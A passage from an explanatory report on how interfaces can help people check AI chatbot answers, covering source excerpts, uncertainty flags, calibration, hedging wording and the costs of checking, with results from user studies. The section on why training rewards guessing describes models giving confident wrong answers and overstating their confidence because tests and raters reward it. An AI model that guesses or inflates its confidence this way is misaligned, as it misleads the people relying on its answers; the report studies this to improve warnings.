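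The second experiment had 90 new participants and errors in four of the ten statements. In one, the chatbot gave the share of visitors aged 45 to 70 who had arrived through email, but it had calculated the share for visitors of all ages. The panel listed every step, so a reader could see that the age filter was missing. Participants rated wrong statements as less accurate when they saw the panels than when they saw code or no evidence.

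But the software had also marked the errors in red, both in the statement and in the panel. Participants could have relied on the colour without comparing anything, so the result may be due more to the warning than to the evidence. The panels were open from the start, so neither experiment shows whether people would have opened them on their own.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested claim-level evidence on experts. The system splits an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims, matches them, and shows which of the answer's claims lack support and which of the papers' claims the answer leaves out. Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and the other with a simpler interface. The simpler interface was already better than most chatbots, because clicking on a sentence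 showed the exact source text.

| Measure | Simpler interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft's wording kept | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |

Only the difference in trust was larger than chance would readily explain. PaperTrail made people trust the AI less, but they kept about as much of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that rewriting the draft was too much work, especially as participants were unpaid and had about 20 minutes for each task. Some participants also found the display cluttered.

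This suggests that the checking rule leaves out the time it takes to correct errors. Finding an error prevents a loss only if the user corrects it, and correcting a paragraph about four technical papers takes much longer than seeing that one of its claims lacks support. A design that helps users find errors may therefore change little if correcting them still takes a lot of work.

However, the study measures reliance by counting changed words, whether or not the changes were improvements. A person who corrected one false number would appear to rely on the AI almost completely. If the drafts were mostly right, keeping three-quarters of the wording may also have been sensible. Without separate results for right and wrong claims, the study can't show whether the participants' new doubts were useful.

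### When software chooses the evidence

An excerpt saves the reader from searching the source, but the reader depends on whoever chose it. Direct quotation is still unusual. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on AI-generated text supported by evidence, found only one paper whose system put exact quotes into its answers.

When an answer quotes its source, software can reliably do part of the checking. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests answers to clinical questions, first has a program confirm that each quote appears word for word in the source. A language model then judges whether the quote fully supports the claim. The first test is almost completely reliable because it only compares two strings of text, but the second requires judgement, and the model can get it wrong.

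Choosing the right passage is difficult too. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that one change in method raised the Qwen model's score for pointing to the right passage from about 6 to 24 out of 100, but lowered its score for citing the right documents from 58 to 49. Other models responded differently, but the example shows that a more precise citation can still point to the wrong document.

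Some methods generate the answer first and then search for the passage most similar to it. This can mislead readers, because a passage may use nearly the same words as a claim and still contradict it. *Attribution Gradients* (2025), which lets readers expand a citation into excerpts, labels each excerpt by how it bears on the claim. The software recognised 73.5% of the excerpts that a human judge considered supportive. The judge found original data or results in only 36.4% of the excerpts it labelled as direct evidence. The rest were mostly argument, interpretation or background.

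Showing more excerpts would reduce the risk of missing the important one, but reading them takes longer. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) describes a compromise in which the reader sees the most useful sentence first and asks for more until the evidence seems sufficient. Pirolli and Card's analysis of document lists supports this order. However, a satisficer may stop at the first sentence that agrees with the answer, even if the next one contradicts it.

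These designs do little to help readers judge the source. Judging sources may even be getting harder, since *The Rise of AI Search* found that AI search links to fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than ordinary search does. A quoted excerpt from Thomas Germain's spoof post about hot-dog-eating journalists would have fully supported Google's answer, so a reader would have had to ask who wrote the page to recognize the spoof.

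## Warnings and confidence signals that point to risky answers

A reader with a source excerpt beside every claim still has to decide which claims to check. In the earlier example of a report with 50 claims, checking became worthwhile only when the reader could pick out the ten risky ones. A self-flag can help with this. It is a signal from the system that all or part of its answer may be wrong, such as the phrase "I'm not sure", a percentage or a red highlight.

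### What a good flag is worth

Suppose a user gets 100 answers and five of them are wrong. Acting on a wrong answer costs £20. Checking an answer costs £0.60, and checks catch 80% of errors. The table compares the average results of four policies over many such batches.

| Policy | Errors caught | Cost of checks | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | £0 | 5 × £20 = £100 | £100 |
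| Check everything | 80% of 5 = 4 | 100 × £0.60 = £60 | 1 × £20 = £20 | £80 |
| Check 20 flagged answers that contain 3.5 errors | 80% of 3.5 = 2.8 | 20 × £0.60 = £12 | 2.2 × £20 = £44 | £56 |
| Check 20 answers flagged at random | 80% of 1 = 0.8 | 20 × £0.60 = £12 | 4.2 × £20 = £84 | £96 |

Good flags save £44 and random ones save £4, although the user does the same amount of checking. The value of a flag depends on two quantities, the share of answers it marks (*φ*, here 20%) and the share of all errors among the marked answers (*s*, here 70%). In the notation of the checking rule, the average saving per answer is

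*pdLs* − *φrt*

Judging a warning requires knowing both the share of wrong answers it flags and the share of right answers it flags. The standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes appears with every answer, right or wrong, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

In the example, a flagged answer has a 17.5% chance of being wrong and an unflagged one has a 1.9% chance. Checking is worthwhile when that chance is above 3.75%, so the user should check only the flagged answers. The flags affect this decision only when an error costs between about £4.30 and £40. If it costs less, even flagged answers aren't worth checking, and if it costs more, the user should check every answer.

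### Where flags come from

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Software can use these probabilities to flag uncertain words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) calculated a word's uncertainty by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, converting the average back into a probability and subtracting it from one. If a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the converted average is the cube root of their product, or about 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is about 29%.

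This number measures how predictable the wording was, not whether the sentence is true. A model might begin a sentence about a museum with "opened", "was founded" or "welcomed its first visitors". Each phrase could have a low probability even if the same correct date followed all three. Other kinds of flag avoid this problem but have different ones.

| Source of the flag | How it works | Main weakness |
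|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Software marks words that the model gave a low probability | Unusual wording looks like doubt |
| Repeated answers | The model answers several times and software measures the disagreement | An error that appears every time goes unmarked |
| Stated confidence | The model adds a percentage or a hedge to its answer | Models tend to overstate their confidence |
| A second model | Another model estimates the chance of an error | The two models may share a mistake |
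| Abstention | The model declines to answer | The user also loses some right answers |

Missing support in the cited pages can also flag risky answers. In Oumi's test of AI Overviews, this flag would have marked at most 61 answers in 100, including up to nine wrong ones. With the costs above, checking only those answers would bring the total cost to about £73 at best, compared with £96 for checking everything. The advantage is modest because the flag marks most answers, but it doesn't depend on the model's own uncertainty.

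### Calibration and selective accuracy

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. To measure it, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 answers at 95% confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 50 at 75% and gets 30 right. The gaps are 5 and 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, which here is 10 points.

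Well-calibrated confidence scores can still be useless for choosing which answers to check. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and labels every answer "95% confident", it is perfectly calibrated, but the user learns nothing about which answers are wrong. A chatbot that labels every right answer "60% confident" and every wrong one "55% confident" is badly calibrated, but a user who noticed the pattern could find every error.

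Selective accuracy measures this ability to separate answers by calculating the accuracy of those that remain after the user sets aside the least confident ones. In the worked example, it is 98.1% for the 80 unflagged answers, compared with 95% for all 100. Users need good separation to decide which answers to check first. They also need good calibration to decide when to stop checking.

### How often current models hold back a wrong answer

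A model that declines to answer when it would have been wrong gives the user a clear warning. Artificial Analysis's factual recall test rewards this, because wrong answers lower the net score and refusals don't. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On a 2026 Artificial Analysis leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 67 on a revised version of the test.

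Much of this improvement came from getting more questions right, but the newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, also seems better at holding back instead of giving a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of questions right and about 24% wrong, so it gave a wrong answer to 73% of the questions it failed to get right. For Claude Fable 5.2, that share was about 57%. It declined or gave a partial answer on the other 43% or so, up from 27%. This comparison is approximate because the test changed.

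Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest figure among current models, at 4%. A model can also get a low figure by refusing too often, so 4% doesn't necessarily indicate an almost perfect warning system. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes next with 8%, and a model that refused every question would have 0%. The figure reflects the share of errors a model avoids, so a user also needs to know how many right answers the model withheld.

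### Why training can reward guessing

Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such guesses to two stages of training.

In the first stage, the model learns from a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only learn them one by one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear just once, Kalai and colleagues' result implies that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. The model would make these errors even if every sentence in that text were true.

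The second stage of training is meant to make the model more useful, and developers judge progress partly by test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but on such a test it still scores higher on average than "I don't know".

A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If an error costs *k* points, a guess with probability *c* of being right earns *c* − (1 − *c*)*k* on average, so it pays only when

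*c* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold rises to 90% if a wrong answer loses nine points.

Like the tests, human ratings can reward a model more for inventing a plausible answer than for admitting ignorance. Developers often train models on these ratings, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

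Models do contain some useful signs of doubt. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so better training could bring more of this information into the answer. The same paper cites a proof that every language model will make errors on some inputs, so users will still need warnings even as models improve.

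### Confidence labels on a screenshot

*When Should I Trust This?* showed 5,151 US adults one screenshot each of a chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. One wrong answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Depending on the group, the screenshot also had a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, icons with a sentence about confidence, or none of these. The confidence level shown didn't depend on whether the answer was right.

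The signals had small effects. People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. Correctness also made little difference at first, with right answers averaging 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Once the researchers revealed whether the chatbot was right, correctness had a very large effect on trust, and the type of signal no longer affected it.

This disappearance doesn't count against confidence signals, because people don't need a forecast once they know the outcome. A more important limitation is that people rated a picture and had no reason to check anything. The experiment therefore can't show whether a 0.15-point gap in perceived accuracy goes with a large increase in checking or no increase.

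### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered eight hard yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers based on Microsoft's Copilot, half of them wrong, and could check them. For two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

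| Group | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |

Only the first-person hedges had clear effects on agreement and overall accuracy. They helped a surprising amount, given that they contained no information about which answers were wrong. They seem to have made people more doubtful in general. Even when a wrong answer had no hedge, people in this group were right 43.6% of the time, about 11 points more than the group that never saw hedges. Extra doubt is useful when half the answers are wrong, but it would help much less with a system that is right 95% of the time.

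People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, which suggests they checked the hedged answers more. However, the researchers recorded clicks only on the AI's own links, and people didn't click significantly more on those.

The exact wording of a confidence signal can strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began "I would answer it's", which expresses no obvious doubt or certainty. A developer could therefore greatly change reliance by rewording a hedge, without making the hedge any more accurate.

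### Colour in search answers and in code

The second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that flags can guide what people check. In it, 120 people compared three pairs of cars using a search tool built on GPT-3. One group saw plain text. A second group saw measurements highlighted in red if their token probability was 50% or less, and a third also saw the other measurements highlighted in green. For the last pair, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement with a low token probability.

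On that pair, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those with red highlights and 58% of those with both colours. Most people with highlights asked at least one more question, while most people without them decided after just one question. The extra questions also tended to come where they were needed. Among people with highlights who began by asking for the full comparison, 5 of 24 followed up on the second pair, where the tool was reliable, compared with 15 of 31 on the third.

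Checking was unusually effective in this experiment. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first about the last pair, so people who asked again could expect the right figures. In ordinary use, asking the same chatbot again may bring the same mistake. Still, people did the extra work for a flat $5 with no bonus for accuracy, which counts against a fixed habit. Their behavior fits satisficing, but it also fits the cost-benefit account, because a follow-up question takes only seconds.

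*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested highlights based on the same kind of probability on computer code, and they failed. Thirty programmers each corrected three short programs written by the AI model Codex. Each programmer saw no highlights on one program, highlights on low-probability tokens on another, and highlights on the code most likely to need editing on the third. To find that code, the researchers had watched six other programmers fix the same programs and highlighted what at least four of them had changed.

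| Highlights | Minutes per program | Tests passed | Highlighted tokens left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 | 38.3% | – |
| Low token probability | 9.58 | 30.0% | 73.9% |
| Likely to need editing | 8.61 | 50.0% | 35.3% |

Only the last kind of highlight helped. Programmers with it finished faster than those with probability highlights, though the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Both methods marked about the same amount of code, so the faster times came from which code was marked. The low-probability tokens included new variable names and ordinary words such as "return", which were unpredictable but correct. In the car comparison, the doubtful tokens were single measurements, and the researchers had arranged for the uncertain measurements to be the unreliable ones.

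The successful highlights were based on edits by people who had already corrected the same code, so they aren't yet a practical product. They do show how much well-placed highlights could help. A company could try to predict such edits from its records of what users change.

### Flags that replace checking

A flag can also discourage people from leaving the answer to check it. Villavicencio and colleagues recorded links and searches while 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with an AI system that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information, and a second saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded red.

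| Display | Opened a link | Searched the web | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 55.7% | 34.2% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Diagram of arguments | 31.8% | 24.7% | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Red words | No clear change | No clear change | 73.0% | 64.8% |

People with the diagram checked much less. One said they hadn't checked because the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. The diagram apparently worked partly as an explanation, so reading it may have felt like checking. The whole-answer score left both kinds of checking largely unchanged, so showing uncertainty does not always reduce checking.

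But people who saw the diagram searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The group without uncertainty information showed no clear difference. This more selective checking didn't raise accuracy, perhaps because people made fewer checks overall and the questions were hard to settle even with a search. The researchers had also deliberately kept scores that showed high confidence in wrong answers, because current systems often produce them.

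*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain from changing how flags are presented. The study gave 18 people two long AI-written texts and allowed them five checks on each. One text had a label of low, medium or high support on every sentence. The other had a ranked list of doubtful details, each with a reason for doubt and a suggested way to check it. Both displays used the same method to estimate support.

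With the labels, people wasted an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages without an error, compared with 0.13 with the list. They also finished faster with the list, in 22 minutes instead of 29. Participants said the labels marked too many sentences, so they still had to work out where to start. Some also found the suggestions useful for wording a search.

Errors must have been common in these texts, since about two-thirds of the checks found one even with the plain labels. The list helped people choose among many errors, which is easier than finding a rare one. People judged 72.5% of the checked passages correctly with the list and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference could be due to chance.

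### Confident errors and unmarked text

Flags based on a model's uncertainty will miss errors when the model shows no uncertainty. A wrong answer that agrees with the page a chatbot found, as in Suzgun and colleagues' news test, may have high token probabilities and come out the same each time the question is asked. Catching it requires a signal from outside the model, such as a conflict between sources or a page older than the event in question.

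Missed errors do more harm if people take the absence of a flag as a sign of safety. Researchers call this the implied truth effect, a term from fake news research in which warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones more believable. One participant in Mei and colleagues' study admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully.

The evidence for this effect with AI answers is mixed. In the programming experiment, people left 87.1% of unmarked tokens unchanged when highlights showed likely edits, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when there were no highlights. But the 79.3% figure includes the code most in need of editing, so it should be lower even if highlights didn't affect how people treated the rest. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, people who saw impersonal hedges caught 32.8% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, about the same as the 33.0% caught by people who never saw hedges.

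If the effect occurs, it will hurt careful users most. Suppose each error in the worked example costs £200 instead of £20. Checking all 100 answers then costs £260, including the loss from the one error that the checks miss. A user who trusts the unflagged answers and checks only the 20 flagged ones saves £48 on checks but pays £452 in total. This user would be better off with no flags if they kept checking every answer.

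Companies could reduce this risk by publishing how often unmarked answers are wrong. A statement such as "About 1 in 50 answers without a warning contains an error" would be enough for most users to decide whether they can accept the risk. It would also be easy to test, unlike a vague assurance that the system marks uncertain statements.

### False alarms and rejected right answers

Even the good flags in the worked example are usually false alarms. Of the 20 flagged answers, 16.5 are right on average, and a user who checks them all finds an error about once in every seven checks. A user who knows the costs should keep checking, but one who sees several false alarms in a row may conclude that the flags are worthless. If users ignored half the flags at random, the total cost would rise from £56 to £78, only slightly less than the cost of checking everything.

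Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce false alarms but miss more errors. The best threshold depends on what an error would cost. By the checking rule, a system should flag an answer when its chance of being wrong is above *rt*/(*dL*). With a £0.60 check that catches 80% of errors, the threshold is 37.5% if an error costs £2, 3.75% if it costs £20, and 0.375% if it costs £200. A system that uses the same threshold for film trivia and drug doses will therefore flag too many trivia answers or too few answers about doses.

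The experiments lasted about an hour at most, so none tested how people respond to weeks of false alarms. In an early sign of the problem, programmers rated the usefulness of highlights based on token probabilities at 2.93 out of 7, compared with 3.92 for highlights of likely edits. They also asked for control over how much the system highlighted.

A warning can do harm even when people take it seriously, because some will reject a right answer without checking it. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, an impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI's answer was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the answer was right. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, such a hedge helps only when more than 43% of hedged answers are wrong. For first-person hedges, the figure is roughly 30%.

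Neither condition holds in the worked example, where only 17.5% of the flagged answers are wrong. If people reacted to those flags as they did to the hedges, they would make more mistakes than with no flags. They might react less strongly to a system they knew was usually right, but the calculation shows why people should check a flagged answer instead of rejecting it. A system could put the relevant source passage next to the warning so that the user can check the answer in seconds.

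### What "85% confident" means to users

The eight people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so they wouldn't have to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

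These readings lead to different decisions. Suppose an answer that the museum is open on Mondays is marked "85% confident". Someone who takes this as an 85% chance of being right should expect a two-minute check to prevent an average loss of £2.40, four times the cost of the check. Someone who thinks the system has already verified the answer will see no reason to check the museum's website before catching the bus.

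Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact. But a percentage is exact only if the reader knows what it counts, for example "of 100 answers with this rating, about 85 are right". For a long answer, the system should also make clear whether one false detail counts as an error. Otherwise, a user can't tell whether 85% means there is a 15% chance that the answer contains an error or that 15% of its claims are wrong.

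A confidence rating can be wrong even when it is a clear percentage. One interviewee expected to be "very mad" if an answer given with high confidence was wrong, and would probably stop using AI. In the experiment, people's trust also fell further when a wrong answer came with high confidence. This gives companies some reason to avoid overconfident ratings, but only for errors that users eventually discover.

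### Pauses and compulsory checks

Some designs try to make people think but don't identify which answers are doubtful. Psychologists call them cognitive forcing functions. A system might make users wait before accepting an answer, or ask them for their own answer first. The second method suits decisions on which people can form an opinion, such as a doctor's diagnosis. It is less useful when someone is looking up a fact they don't know, such as when a museum opened.

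At £0.30 a minute, a ten-second pause on each answer costs £0.05, or £5 for 100 answers. Errors cost £100 in total in the worked example, so the pause is worthwhile if it leads people to catch at least one in twenty of the errors they would otherwise have accepted. Unless the pause also leads people to check another source, they will catch only errors that conflict with what they already know. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, everyone had to wait ten seconds, yet 63 of the 199 participants never opened an outside source. The pause may still have encouraged some of the others to check, but the experiment had no group without it for comparison.

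Requiring checks on high-stakes topics looks more promising, because the possible loss is often easier to recognise than the chance of error. Suppose an error would cost £200 in 10 of the 100 answers and £5 in the other 90, and that 5% of each group are wrong. As before, the flags mark 20% of the answers and 70% of the errors.

| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Check nothing | £122.50 |
| Check everything | £84.50 |
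| Check only flagged answers | £65.90 |
| Check only the ten high-stakes answers | £48.50 |
| Check the high-stakes answers and any others with a flag | £46.70 |

Here a rule based on stakes alone works better than good flags alone, and adding the flags to it saves only another £1.80. The rule doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty, so it also covers confident errors.

The stakes would be harder to judge in real systems, because a question's topic is only a rough guide. A question about a drug dose could come from a patient about to take the drug or from a student doing a crossword, and the system may have no information to distinguish them. If it required both to check the answer, the student would have good reason to click through without reading.

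A compulsory check also ensures only that users complete a step. In the experiment with the fictitious system Theta, people who chose to open a source answered only 37% of the questions correctly when the AI was wrong. People forced to open one would probably do no better, unless the system took them to the relevant passage.
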